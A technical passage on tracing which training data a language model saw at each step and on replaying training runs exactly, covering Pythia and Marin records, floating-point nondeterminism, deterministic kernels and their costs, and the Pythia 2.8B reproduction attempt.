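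Small counting errors are common in this work. Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* includes a user's report that Pythia's tool for extracting batches cut off the last batch requested, and a proposed correction to the tool's description of how it numbers the data. In the discussion that prakharg24 started, another user reported that the stored sequences have 2,050 tokens rather than 2,049, but those in pietrolesci's copy have 2,049. An error of one token per sequence would put the reader a whole sequence away from the right place after two batches.

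### From a sequence to its documents

With the three lists that NVIDIA's software builds, a researcher can look up which sequence is at a given position, where that sequence starts and ends, and which documents it came from. Going from a document to a training step is less straightforward, because a document may not correspond to exactly one step.

In NVIDIA's example, sequences have 1,024 tokens and document 8 has 1,536. The software goes through the corpus several times and puts three copies of document 8 in the document index. Packing and shuffling then spread the copies across six sequences:

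| Position in training | Sequence | Tokens from document 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 to 24 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 2 | 513 to 1,536 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,049 to 1,536 |
| 4 | 1 | 1,025 to 1,536, then 1 to 512 |
| 6 | 5 | 25 to 1,048 |

Suppose each batch has two sequences. Batch 0 uses positions 0 and 1, so by checkpoint 1 the model has trained on the first 1,024 tokens of document 8 and none of the last 512. A lookup that returned only document names would list document 8 under batch 0. A researcher might then test checkpoint 1 on a sentence from the end of the document and conclude that the model had forgotten it, when the model had not yet trained on it. A lookup should therefore return the range of tokens along with the document.

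Pythia's saved batches can't supply these ranges, because they lack separator tokens. To recover the documents, a researcher needs another EleutherAI dataset and its index maps. This dataset holds the tokenized documents as they were before the software cut them into sequences. pietrolesci's release includes the index maps for the deduplicated Pile. Schoelkopf explained that users must load the dataset through GPT-NeoX's original code with the right settings, because that code does the shuffling and cutting.

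The record also has to match the exact model being studied. Someone who used the index files for the wrong Pythia seed would get real text from the Pile, but not the text their model saw at that step, and they might not notice. Sometimes the corpus is also in doubt. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* presents evidence that the 2.8-billion-parameter "deduplicated" Pythia model was trained on the standard Pile.

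### When the batch size changes

If the batch size varied, the researcher has to add up the batches instead of multiplying. Step t starts at position

S(t) = B₀ + B₁ + … + Bₜ₋₁

where B₀ is the number of sequences in the batch at step 0, B₁ the number at step 1, and so on. The step ends just before position S(t + 1).

Marin's temporary cut from 8,192 sequences per batch to 7,680, at step 18,500, shows the effect. By step 20,000 the 32-billion-parameter model had used

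18,500 × 8,192 + 1,500 × 7,680 = 163,072,000 sequences.

Multiplying 20,000 steps by a constant batch of 8,192 gives 163,840,000 sequences, which is 768,000 too many, or about 3.1 billion tokens. That error can make a checkpoint seem to have trained on data it had not yet seen. For example, the constant batch size would put position 163,500,000 in step 19,958, before a checkpoint saved at step 20,000. The real schedule puts it in step 20,055, after that checkpoint was saved.

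Published token counts can help confirm a batch-size schedule. Marin reports 2.679 trillion tokens for the first 80,000 steps and 2.684 trillion for the next 80,000, which all used batches of 8,192. The difference of about 5.3 billion tokens comes from some smaller batches in the first 80,000 steps.

### When the corpus repeats

The Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile finished their first pass through its tokens, about 207 billion, near step 98,700. Because 207 billion is rounded, the exact point could be about 240 steps earlier or later. The rest of the run, about 93 billion tokens, was a second pass.

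For text from the second pass, a lookup by step finds only the most recent exposure. To measure how well the model has memorised a passage from step 120,000, a researcher also has to find out when the model first trained on it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* avoided this problem by using only checkpoints up to step 95,000.

Comparing whole sequences is a poor way to find the earlier copy, because packing can cut the text differently each time. Suppose a 300-token document starts 100 tokens into a sequence on the first pass and 1,900 tokens into one on the second. The whole document is in one sequence on the first pass, but on the second its first 148 tokens are in one sequence and the remaining 152 are in another. Searching for a short run of tokens from the document is much more likely to find both copies, though it can miss a copy if the cut falls inside that run.

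Step 98,700 separates the first pass through the data from the second only if the software finished one pass before starting the next. Biderman and colleagues mark the start of a second epoch in their charts. But software that shuffles all epochs together, as in NVIDIA's example, can place two copies of one document ahead of the first copy of another. A researcher can't detect this mixing from the arithmetic, and so should count how often a passage occurs in the saved batches up to the checkpoint.

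### Leaving out abandoned training

When developers go back to an old checkpoint and try again, two different batches can have the same step number. Marin's model has several such forks:

| Steps | What the developers did | Tokens | In the final model's history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 80,000 | Original run | 2.679 trillion | Yes |
| 80,000 to about 82,000 | Tried to cure the run's instability | about 0.02 trillion | No |
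| 80,000 to 160,000 | Continued with a changed architecture | 2.684 trillion | Yes |
| 160,000 to 192,000 | First attempt at the last stage, "Bison" | 1.074 trillion | No |
| 160,000 to 192,000 | Second attempt, "Mantis" | 1.074 trillion | Yes |

"Step 170,000" could mean a batch from Bison or one from Mantis. The safest method is to trace the checkpoint back to the saved state from which its run started, then repeat from that state until reaching step 0. For the Mantis model, this path contains 6.437 trillion tokens, which matches the total Marin gives for the finished model. The path for a Bison checkpoint includes the Bison data but not the Mantis data.

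The data can also change within a stage. Marin added a collection of Python code to the Mantis mixture at around step 174,000 and reduced the shares of some other datasets to make room. That step number is approximate, so a researcher looking up the batches near the change would need the exact step from the configuration or the logs. Mantis also used a different shuffle from the earlier stages, so the lookup has to switch permutations at step 160,000.

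### When a run resumes with different settings

Large runs divide each batch among many workers, which are processors or groups of processors. The library documented in Kempner Institute's *Sampler* deals out the shuffled sequences to the workers in turn. With four workers, worker 0 gets positions 0, 4, 8 and so on, and worker 1 gets 1, 5, 9 and so on. When the run resumes, each worker multiplies the number of completed batches by the number of sequences it takes per batch, and skips that many sequences in its own list.

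This works as long as the total batch size stays the same. Suppose four workers take 8 sequences each and the run stops after 100 batches, having used positions 0 to 3,199. If it resumes with two workers that take 16 each, both skip 1,600 entries and training continues correctly from position 3,200. If it resumes with three workers that take 8 each, they skip 800 entries each, or 2,400 in all, so training continues from position 2,400 and repeats 800 sequences. With eight workers taking 8 each, it would continue from position 6,400 and miss 3,200 sequences in that epoch.

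Resuming training is more fragile with a mixture of datasets. The same library builds a list for each worker according to the datasets' shares, then shuffles it. If the number of workers or the shares change, the library builds new lists, and the entries it skips no longer match those already used in training. Some text may repeat and some may drop out. The Kempner Institute describes resumption as robust only when both settings stay the same. The saved state includes the old number of workers, though only for diagnosis, so a researcher can compare this number across restarts. If either setting changed, working out what the model received requires rebuilding the lists from before and after the change.

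### Checks in the SwaFlow release

Oba and colleagues provide three checks with SwaFlow's code:

- The round-trip check takes the tokens that the data loader delivered at one step and compares them with the documents that the lookup tool names for that step. To do this, the software reads those documents again from the source files and tokenizes them again.
- The rebuild check regenerates the build plan and the held-out split, and tests whether they match the originals byte for byte.
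- The held-out check tests whether any text reserved for evaluation appears in a training position.

The rebuild check isn't enough to verify a lookup, because the software could perfectly regenerate a plan that pointed to the wrong documents. The round-trip check is stronger because it compares the answer with the tokens that the loader delivered. The held-out check is important because researchers often compare a model's performance on training text and unseen text, and any overlap between the two would make the difference look smaller than it is.

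All three checks passed on a build of 1 billion tokens made with the same software. That is enough data for about 119 steps of SwaFlow's training, and the main runs used 2 trillion tokens. Oba and colleagues wrote the checks so that others can run them on the full build.

They tested the full release differently, using only the published files to trace 170 sequences from eight places in the training order, covering all six sources in the corpus. In every case, the tokens produced from the documents exactly matched those used in training. This is good evidence against large faults such as a shifted index, because a shift would make every later lookup wrong. It is weaker evidence against scattered errors. If 1% of the roughly 977 million sequences used in the main runs had wrong entries, a random sample of 170 would miss all the errors about 18% of the time.

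### The data delivered and the data intended

Marin's contaminated mathematics data show why a check should use the tokens the model received in training. The Bison run was the one trained on the outdated copy, which contained the leaked GSM8K questions.

Although Bison had trained on a leaked copy of the GSM8K test, including the answers, it scored only 54.7%, about 22 points below the weakest model in Marin's comparison. Marin traced the low score to formatting. The standard version of the test includes special tags around calculations, and the leaked copy did not. After training on the leaked copy, the model gave the tags very low probability, which seems to have disrupted its answers. It did much better on the same questions without the tags. Checking for contamination only where scores were suspiciously high would have missed this case.

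After Marin replaced the mathematics data and repeated the stage as Mantis, the score rose to 69.1%. This rise doesn't isolate the effect of the leaked questions, because Mantis also had a different shuffle and other changes to its mixture. Bison also did poorly on MATH, a separate mathematics benchmark that Marin had no reason to think had leaked. Bison's weakness in mathematics may therefore have had other causes too.

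If a researcher had rebuilt Bison's data from the corrected code, a round-trip check would probably have found a mismatch even at a step that used none of the leaked questions. Removing a file changes the length of the list that the software shuffles, so the rebuilt order would probably differ wherever training used that collection.

A safeguard that takes less storage is to save a checksum of every batch as it reaches the model. At 32 bytes per batch, the checksums for a full Pythia run would take about 4.6 MB. The developer could use them to detect that a rebuilt batch differs from the original, but not to recover what the original contained. To recover the contents, the developer also has to keep the processed files, including any cached copies that training used.

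### A checklist for lookups

1. Identify the exact model, seed and run, and confirm that the checkpoint's label counts parameter updates.
2. Trace the checkpoint back through every restart to step 0, and leave out abandoned branches.
3. Add up the batch sizes along that path. Note each change in the mixture, the shuffle or the number of workers.
4. Compare the resulting token total with the published one.
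5. Find the documents and the token ranges within them, then search for earlier copies of the same text.
6. At several steps, including one late in the run, compare the tokens delivered in training with the source documents after tokenizing them again.
7. Save the versions of the corpus, tokenizer and code with the result.

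## Rerunning training from the record

A researcher with a full training state and a record of the data order can rerun part of training, perhaps to get checkpoints that the original run didn't save or to change one batch and see what happens. But the same starting state and the same data in the same order can still produce a slightly different model, because computers round the results of arithmetic and two runs may round differently.

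### Why the grouping of a sum matters

Training software stores most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to a number the format can represent. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *RepDL*, give an example in the common 32-bit format, which keeps about seven decimal digits:

(0.5 + 10⁹) − 10⁹ = 0

0.5 + (10⁹ − 10⁹) = 0.5

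Near one billion, neighbouring numbers in this format are 64 apart, so adding 0.5 to 10⁹ gives 10⁹, and the result of the first line is 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.5 is added, so the result is 0.5.

The same thing happens when software adds up gradients. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, whose exact sum is 101.2. If it adds them one at a time, 100.4 rounds to 100 at every step and the total is 100. If it adds them in pairs, the first pair rounds to 100, the second gives 0.8, and their sum of 100.8 rounds to 101.

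### Where two runs can round differently

Large runs divide each batch among many GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation. If a GPU's share doesn't fit in its memory, the GPU processes it in smaller pieces, called microbatches, and adds up their gradients before the update, which is called gradient accumulation. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on 64 GPUs that each processed 16 sequences at once, for a batch of 1,024. Someone with 8 GPUs that can each hold 8 sequences needs 16 accumulation steps to process the same batch, and the software then adds up the gradients in different groups.

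The GPUs then combine their totals over a network, and how the totals are grouped depends on the number of GPUs and the route the data takes. Inside each GPU, programs called kernels carry out operations such as matrix multiplication by splitting them into many small sums. In some kernels, whichever part finishes first adds its result first, so the order can change between two runs on the same machine. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large language model from China, these changes in order occur mainly in the backward pass, the stage that computes gradients. Some libraries also time several kernels and use the fastest, which may differ from run to run.

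Rounding can differ even when the order stays the same. When the three-digit computer calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02, the exact product is 1.0201. If the computer rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, the result is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the result is 0.0001. Both methods are common, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that compilers choose between them differently on different hardware.

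### How a small difference grows

Each update starts from the parameters that the last one produced, so a rounding difference carries forward and can grow. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice, changing only one weight by the smallest amount the 32-bit format allows. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

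Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers on many inputs. When Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of an image classifier that differed only because of nondeterministic kernels, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but two copies disagreed on 10.5% of test images on average. Changing the data order had almost the same effect, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points and 10.6% disagreement. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, fixed the starting parameters and batch order of another image classifier and still saw nearly 74% of the usual spread in accuracy.

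These were small models. Summers and Dinneen found the same pattern in a language model, but that model was also small and had an older, recurrent design. The experiments show that rounding can matter as much as data order, but not how much it matters for a large modern model.

### What a replay has to fix

To get identical parameters, a researcher has to match everything that can affect the arithmetic. The following list draws largely on Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, which describes a tool for debugging training runs:

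- **Data position.** The replay must start with the batch that followed the saved state and divide it into the same microbatches.
- **Random-number streams.** Many models use random numbers during training, for example to switch off parts of the network or add noise. The replay must continue each stream from the point it had reached.
- **Optimizer and schedule.** The replay needs the optimizer's running averages and the position in the learning-rate schedule.
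- **Software versions.** A new library, compiler or driver can change how an operation rounds.
- **Kernels and numerical settings.** The software must use deterministic kernels, stop choosing kernels by speed, and keep the same number formats.
- **Reduction order.** The GPUs must combine their gradients in the same grouping as before.

SwaFlow's released states lack one item on this list, the random-number state used to generate the noise that the main models train on. They restore the optimizer, the schedule and the data position exactly, so someone who resumes from one gets the right text but different noise. Oba and colleagues had kept the random-number state for some of their own experiments. When they branched the three smaller models at 1.9 trillion tokens, each branch received exactly the same noise as the run it came from. The 3-billion-parameter branch drew new noise because its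 starting point lacked the random-number state.

One way to avoid this problem is to compute each random number directly from the seed and a position, as a keyed permutation does for data order, so that there is no stream to save. SwaFlow does this for one setting, the length of the noise-free beginning that it gives some sequences in a late stage of training. It computes that length from the sequence's position in the data order.

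### Levels of success

Zhou and colleagues distinguish three levels of agreement between two runs. At the weakest level, the runs are statistically similar, with comparable losses or test scores. At the next level, they are numerically close, with values that agree within some tolerance. At the strongest level, they are bitwise identical.

The middle level is the hardest to interpret because no single tolerance suits every quantity. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's output scores but signal a serious fault in the loss. A bitwise comparison needs no tolerance, and the first value that differs shows where the runs diverged.

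Changing the type of hardware can also break bitwise agreement between runs. The deterministic modes in common training software usually ensure identical results only when runs use the same kind of machine. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions. One reason is that GPUs with different numbers of computing units split the same calculation into different pieces.

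### Exact resumption on the same hardware

The best-known early example is PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022. According to Zhou and colleagues, its developers could restart training from any checkpoint and get bitwise identical results, but they had to control the whole hardware and software system closely. Zhou and colleagues consider such control rare and warn that upgrading a single library can break it.

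Levanter, the library Marin uses, gives other developers something similar. In *Levanter*, their announcement of the library, Hall, Zhou and Liang promise that the same code on the same hardware configuration will produce identical results, even if the run stops and resumes several times. Each checkpoint includes the optimizer values and the main random-number state, and a log records the code version, the configuration and the installed packages. As evidence, they show four runs whose loss curves coincide exactly. Checksums of the parameters would have been stronger evidence, because a plot can't reveal very small differences.

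Levanter's documentation promises reproducibility only on TPUs, Google's AI processors. It also warns that resuming on a different number of hosts, the machines that control the processors, breaks reproducibility. The batches should stay the same, but a different number of processors can change how the software groups the gradients.

### Exact results on different hardware

Two libraries aim for identical results across different processors. Standard libraries compute basic functions such as logarithms with slightly different precision, so Microsoft's RepDL always returns the representable number nearest to the exact answer. It also adds numbers in a fixed order. This can still keep a GPU busy, because a neural network computes many separate sums and the GPU can work on them in parallel. One type of layer in the image classifier ResNet-50 has 802,816 sums per image, far more than the 6,912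 cores of an A100 GPU. RepDL's main limitation is that it supports only 32-bit numbers, while developers increasingly train in smaller formats.

RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, supports smaller formats and runs on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It often has to adopt the behaviour of the least capable device. For example, Apple GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, so RepOps makes the other processors do the same. For expressions like 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02, RepDL rounds once and RepOps rounds twice. Either rule gives reproducible results if every device follows it.

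Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 GPUs. They designed the run so that an outsider could check any step on a single device. Each main training step used 288 microbatches. The checking software processes these one after another and adds up the gradients in the same grouping as the cluster, first within each GPU, then across the 8 GPUs in each machine, then across the machines. The single device takes much longer but gets the same bits, because it performs the same additions in the same order.

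### What deterministic computation costs

How much exact reproducibility slows training depends mostly on whether the results have to match across different hardware. On a single kind of GPU, most operations can be made deterministic with little slowdown, according to Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *DASH*. The exception is the backward pass of attention, the part of a model that combines information from different positions in the text. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, making this pass deterministic lowers its speed by up to 37.9%, because some parts of the GPU have to wait to add their results in order. Qiang and colleagues reordered the work to reduce the waiting, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before.

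That figure is for one operation rather than a whole training run. At 37.9% lower speed, the pass takes 61% longer. If the pass took up 20% of each training step, the step would take about 12% longer.

*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) removes the waiting by adding integers. The method fixes a scale in advance, rounds each partial gradient to a whole number on that scale, and adds the results. On a scale of tenths, the earlier example becomes 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is 1,012 in any order. On an H100 GPU, the method's deterministic backward pass was 5% faster than the fastest nondeterministic kernel in the comparison.

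*DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic kernels with "minimal performance overhead" for a much larger model, but gives no figure. Xie and colleagues likewise say only that RepDL can be mildly slower. *Verde* (2025), an earlier paper that used RepOps, reported a 300% overhead for training a small language model on some single-GPU systems, so training took four times as long.

| Source | What it measured | Results match across | Cost |
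|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | cuDNN, a library of GPU kernels | Runs on one system | About 15% slower |
| Qiang and colleagues | FlashAttention-3 backward pass | Runs on one GPU type | Up to 37.9% lower speed |
| Achanta | FlashAttention-4 backward pass | Runs on one GPU type | Up to 25% lower speed |
| Achanta | FoldAttention backward pass | Runs on one GPU type | 5% faster than the fastest nondeterministic kernel |
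| *Verde* | Training a small language model | Different hardware | Up to 4 times as long |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training Open-1B on 8 GPUs | Different hardware | 6.8 times as long |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training Open-1B on 48 GPUs | Different hardware | 5.2 times as long |

The Open-1B figures understate how much reproducible arithmetic slows training, because they compare RepOps using 8-bit numbers for much of its work with standard software using 16-bit numbers. When both used 16-bit numbers on 8 GPUs, RepOps took 12.2 times as long as the standard software. Donaghy and colleagues chose the 8-bit format to save time, but after 400 billion tokens the model's loss had drifted about 0.2 from that of the standard 16-bit run. With 48 GPUs, a step took about 4.2 seconds in the standard software, 21.7 seconds in RepOps, and 27.9 seconds in RepOps with a checksum of the training state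 computed at every step.

### The attempt to reproduce Pythia 2.8B

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* shows that a researcher can learn a lot from a replay that isn't exact. Other researchers suspected that Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter "deduplicated" model had trained on the standard Pile. To test this, the author restarted training from the model's published step-0 checkpoint on each version of the corpus and measured which run came closer to the later checkpoints.

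The first difficulty was finding sound checkpoints. EleutherAI had published five versions of its standard and deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter models. The first two versions were identical and had no obvious faults. In the third, every checkpoint of both models was a copy of a final checkpoint from the earlier releases. In the fourth and fifth, the deduplicated model was sound but the standard model was not. Depending on the version and file format, downloading the standard model gave either identical parameters at every step or a copy of the deduplicated model from the corresponding step. Anyone who used those copies to study the effect of deduplication would have been comparing the deduplicated model with itself. EleutherAI was repairing the files when the results were published.

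The author used two measures of how close two sets of parameters were. If θ is one model's parameters in a single long list and φ is the other's, then

cosine similarity = (θ · φ) / (‖θ‖ ‖φ‖)

L2 distance = ‖θ − φ‖

Cosine similarity compares only the direction of two lists of numbers, and equals 1 when they point the same way. L2 distance also reflects their size. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 but an L2 distance of about 2.24.

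The original run had used 64 GPUs with no accumulation. The author had at most 16, and tried several ways of dividing the batch:

| GPUs | Sequences per GPU at once | Accumulation steps | Cosine, standard | Cosine, deduplicated | L2, standard | L2, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A40s | 4 | 32 | 0.999984 | 0.999982 | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| 8 A40s | 8 | 16 | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
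| 16 A40s | 8 | 8 | 0.999994 | 0.999992 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 A100s | 16 | 8 | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.69 | 3.01 |

In every row, the run on the standard Pile came closer to the published "deduplicated" model, but the differences are small. Going from 32 accumulation steps to 8 on the A40s reduced the L2 distance for the standard Pile by 1.39, about five times the gap between the two corpora.

The author concluded that the number of accumulation steps affected the reproduction most, but the last row gives reason to doubt this. With 8 A100s, the author halved the accumulation steps from 16 to 8 by giving each GPU more sequences at once, and the distances barely changed. A separate test had found almost no difference between the two types of GPU, so the improvement with 16 A40s may have come from using more GPUs. The write-up's explanation, that accumulation changes how the software groups the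 sum, came from the AI model Claude, and the author did not test it separately. Changing the attention kernel or the software versions made little difference.

As a control, the author repeated the experiment with the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model, which nobody suspected of having been trained on the wrong data. This time the run on the deduplicated Pile stayed closer to the original, as expected. At step 8 the L2 distance was 0.06 for both corpora. At step 128 it was 3.89 for the deduplicated Pile and 5.06 for the standard one, a gap of 30%. By step 1,000 the distances were 113.34 and 121.67, a gap of only 7%. By then both runs had drifted so far from the original that the choice of corpus made relatively little difference, so an inexact replay may be most informative early on.

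The author also compared the suspect model with the standard and deduplicated models from Pythia's earlier release. At all four steps tested, the suspect model was more similar to the standard one. At step 143,000, for example, its cosine similarity was 0.456 with the standard model and 0.418 with the deduplicated one. But at step 64,000 the two earlier models were more similar to each other (0.367) than either was to the suspect model, even though they had trained on different corpora. The author calls this evidence extremely noisy.

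The author describes the overall result as "convincing but not conclusive". Every comparison pointed the same way and the control pointed the other way, but no run matched the published parameters exactly, so the author could only show which corpus fitted better.

Another test with the 70-million-parameter model gives a further reason for caution. EleutherAI's preshuffled files are already in training order, so shuffling them again should make a replay worse, but at step 128 the L2 distance was 3.93 without the extra shuffle and 3.89 with it. The run without the extra shuffle should have come much closer if it differed from the original only in rounding, so some other setting may have been wrong. A different copy of the deduplicated Pile, which the software had to shuffle itself, gave a distance of 5.14, slightly worse than the 5.06 for the wrong corpus. The way the software prepared the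 data could therefore affect the result as much as the choice of corpus. A bitwise match on one corpus would settle the question, but it would probably require the original arrangement of 64 GPUs, and even that might fail if the original kernels were nondeterministic.

### What each level is good enough for

Statistically similar runs are enough to study the effect of a kind of data, such as whether more mathematics improves a model's arithmetic. The researcher needs several runs with each data mix, because a single pair can differ by chance. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.31 points, so a half-point gap between one pair would be weak evidence.

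A numerically close replay can fill in checkpoints that the developer didn't save. For example, a researcher could replay the 1,000 steps between two of Pythia's regular checkpoints, save the model every 50 steps, and compare the end of the replay with the second published checkpoint. If the end of the replay is much closer to that checkpoint than the first published checkpoint is, the new checkpoints are probably good enough to show roughly when an ability appeared. A close replay can also help show which of two possible corpora a model was trained on, but the researcher needs a control whose training data are known.

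Bitwise replay is necessary to show that a run performed exactly the calculations in its record, and it is the most reliable way to trace a fault. Without it, Hall and colleagues explain, a developer who changes a setting after a sudden jump in the loss can't tell whether the change fixed the problem or the jump would have disappeared by chance.

Exact replay also helps a researcher test the effect of one batch. If an unaltered replay matches the original exactly, any difference after replacing the batch must come from the replacement. That still doesn't show that the text in the batch mattered, since changing a single bit can also make training diverge. The researcher would need to repeat the replay several times, substituting a different unrelated batch each time, and check whether the behaviour always changes in the same way.

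## Whether recording changes the trained model

Recording data order can be as simple as saving a list of sequence numbers, which should not affect the model. But developers often do other things alongside it. They may measure the numbers inside the model during training, force the computation to be deterministic, or choose an order because it is easy to recompute. These steps can slow training, change how the software rounds, or change which text goes into each batch.

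### Saving the list of sequences

A training step computes new parameters from the old ones, the batch, the optimizer's stored values, the learning rate and any random numbers the model uses. A log of sequence numbers is not one of these inputs. The software already has the numbers of the sequences in each batch, so a logger only has to copy them to a file. For Pythia, this is 1,024 numbers per step, or about 4 KB.

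The record often exists before training starts. EleutherAI computed the index maps for its extra Pythia seeds in advance, and the training software used them to select the next sequence. A keyed permutation also fixes the order beforehand, so in both cases the developer only has to log departures from the plan.

A badly written logger could still change the model, most easily through random numbers. Suppose a model switches off a unit when its random number is below 0.5, and the next four numbers in the stream are 0.71, 0.22, 0.93 and 0.40. Three units would normally receive the first three numbers, so only the second unit would switch off. If the logger first draws a number from the same stream to decide whether to save a sample of the text, the units receive 0.22, 0.93 and 0.40 instead, and the first and third switch off. Every later draw also shifts by one place. A logger with its own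 random-number generator avoids this.

A logger could also take a batch from the data loader to inspect it without returning it, so training skips that batch. Or it could slow the machine while a library is timing several kernels, and the library might then select one that rounds differently. These are faults in particular loggers, and a developer can test for them.

### The test that would settle it

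The decisive test is to run the same stretch of training with logging on and with logging off, and compare the results bit for bit. Both runs need to start from the same full training state and use deterministic settings on the same hardware. The developer should first run the stretch twice without logging, because if those two runs differ, a difference between the runs with and without logging could not be attributed to the logging.

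A comparison of runs with and without recording should cover the optimizer's values and the state of the random-number generator as well as the parameters. An extra random draw changes the generator's state immediately, even if the model doesn't use another random number until much later. It would also help to deliberately add an extra draw to one run and confirm that the comparison detects it.

The test can be short. If the full states match after one step, the next step starts from identical conditions, so only something the logger does during that step can cause a difference. The test therefore needs to include each kind of event the logger handles, such as opening a new file, starting a new epoch or resuming after a restart.

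None of the works cited so far reports such a test, although a developer may well have run one without publishing it. The closest result is for OLMo 2, whose saved index file matched the indices logged during training. This shows that the record was accurate, but the two lists would have matched even if the logger had changed the model's parameters. The claim that an index log is harmless is therefore based on how training software works, and no published measurement yet confirms it.

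### Measuring tensors during training

Tensors are the arrays of numbers that a model computes at each stage, including its gradients. Recording them takes much more work than recording sequence numbers, and Zhou and colleagues give the best figures for the overhead. Their tool, OpGuard, helps engineers at ByteDance find faults by comparing two training runs. It first runs each one for a few steps to find the operations they share, such as attention and normalisation. It then adds a small program before and after each operation to compute a fingerprint of the tensors going in and coming out. Finally, it lines up the two lists of fingerprints and finds the first one that differs.

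The fingerprint uses XOR, the digit-by-digit comparison from the Feistel network. In the simplest version, the software combines all the numbers in a tensor with XOR. For 0110, 1011 and 0011, the result is 1110. If a fault changes the second number to 1010, the result becomes 1111. The order of the numbers doesn't affect the result, so it stays the same however several processors divide the tensor. In this simple version, though, two changes to the same digit in different numbers would cancel out.

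When Zhou and colleagues replaced XOR with an ordinary sum, OpGuard found the exact location of only 14 of 20 faults. Sums missed some changes to a single bit or a single token.

The cost depends on how much the software measures. The last column applies each slowdown to a run that would normally take 30 days.

| Method | What it measures | Time compared with normal training | A 30-day run takes |
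|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse checks | Some of the data passing between processors | 1.00 to 1.01 times | 30 to 30.3 days |
| Trusted mode | Most operations, except a few that engineers rarely suspect | 1.25 to 1.45 times | 37.5 to 43.5 days |
| Full mode | Every shared operation | 1.8 to 1.95 times | 54 to 58.5 days |
| Synchronous tracer | Operations, with a pause for all processors each time | 3.75 times | 112.5 days |
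| Full tensor dumps | Complete copies of the tensors | About 3,000 times | About 246 years |

The sparse checks have low enough overhead to run throughout training. They detected 21 machines that had passed the manufacturers' health checks but were silently producing wrong results.

Measuring can also change what happens in a run. The synchronous tracer made 4 of the 20 faults impossible to reproduce. Many of the faults that Zhou and colleagues studied were races, in which two pieces of work use the same memory at the same time and the result depends on which reaches it first. If the software waits for all work to finish before each measurement, the two pieces may never overlap, and the fault disappears. One of the races had been in a widely used PyTorch kernel for seven years. It altered a few numbers in a gradient and changed the loss at the next step by only 0.00001.

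This result shows that a change in timing can hide a fault, or perhaps expose one, but it doesn't show that an index log harms a model. A logger can save sequence numbers without waiting for the GPUs, because the main processor has those numbers before it sends out the batch. OpGuard handles its fingerprints similarly, computing each one in the same queue of GPU work as the operation it measures and writing the results to disk in the background.

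If the training software contains a race condition, any change in timing might alter the trained model, including a change caused by logging. Two runs without logging might also differ, so the test that compares training with logging on and off needs two runs with logging off as a control.

### Whether deterministic settings affect quality

Deterministic computation slows training by widely varying amounts, as the figures for replay showed, but there is no obvious reason for it to produce a worse model on average. A deterministic kernel usually performs the same additions as a faster one, but always in the same order, which is one of many valid orders. Qiang and colleagues repeated identical backward passes and found that the gradients from nondeterministic attention kernels differed by about 0.0001 between passes, whereas those from deterministic kernels were identical.

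*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large model, is deterministic from end to end. Determinism evidently did not prevent its developers from training a leading model. But without a nondeterministically trained version to compare it with, nobody can say whether determinism made the model slightly better or worse.

Testing directly whether deterministic settings change average accuracy would take many training runs. The accuracy of Summers and Dinneen's image classifier varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 76 runs with deterministic settings and 76 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points at the 5% significance level. That many runs is practical for a small classifier but not for a large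 language model.

Making training deterministic can change the model's quality if it requires a different calculation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* notes that PyTorch's deterministic mode stops with an error when it has no deterministic version of an operation. If the developer replaces that operation with another, the model changes. The number format can also affect quality. Open-1B's loss drifted from that of a standard run, but this could be due to its 8-bit numbers.

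Determinism may improve a model trained by reinforcement learning, because it can remove rounding differences between the program that generates text and the program that trains the model. Suppose the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the training program, using the same parameters, gives it 0.21. The ratio of new to old probability should be 1, but the training program calculates 1.05, as if the model had already changed. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) warns that such gaps can significantly affect learning, because the model is in effect training on text from a slightly different model. The paper introduces kernels that make the two programs' results identical bit for bit.

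### Marin's shuffle

A developer who wants a compact record may choose a data order that is easy to recompute, and a poor choice can affect training. Marin first shuffled the data for its 32-billion-parameter model with the affine map, the simpler of the two keyed permutations, because it took little compute and needed no stored list. Marin also expected a weak shuffle to do little harm, because the training software drew from each dataset in fixed proportions.

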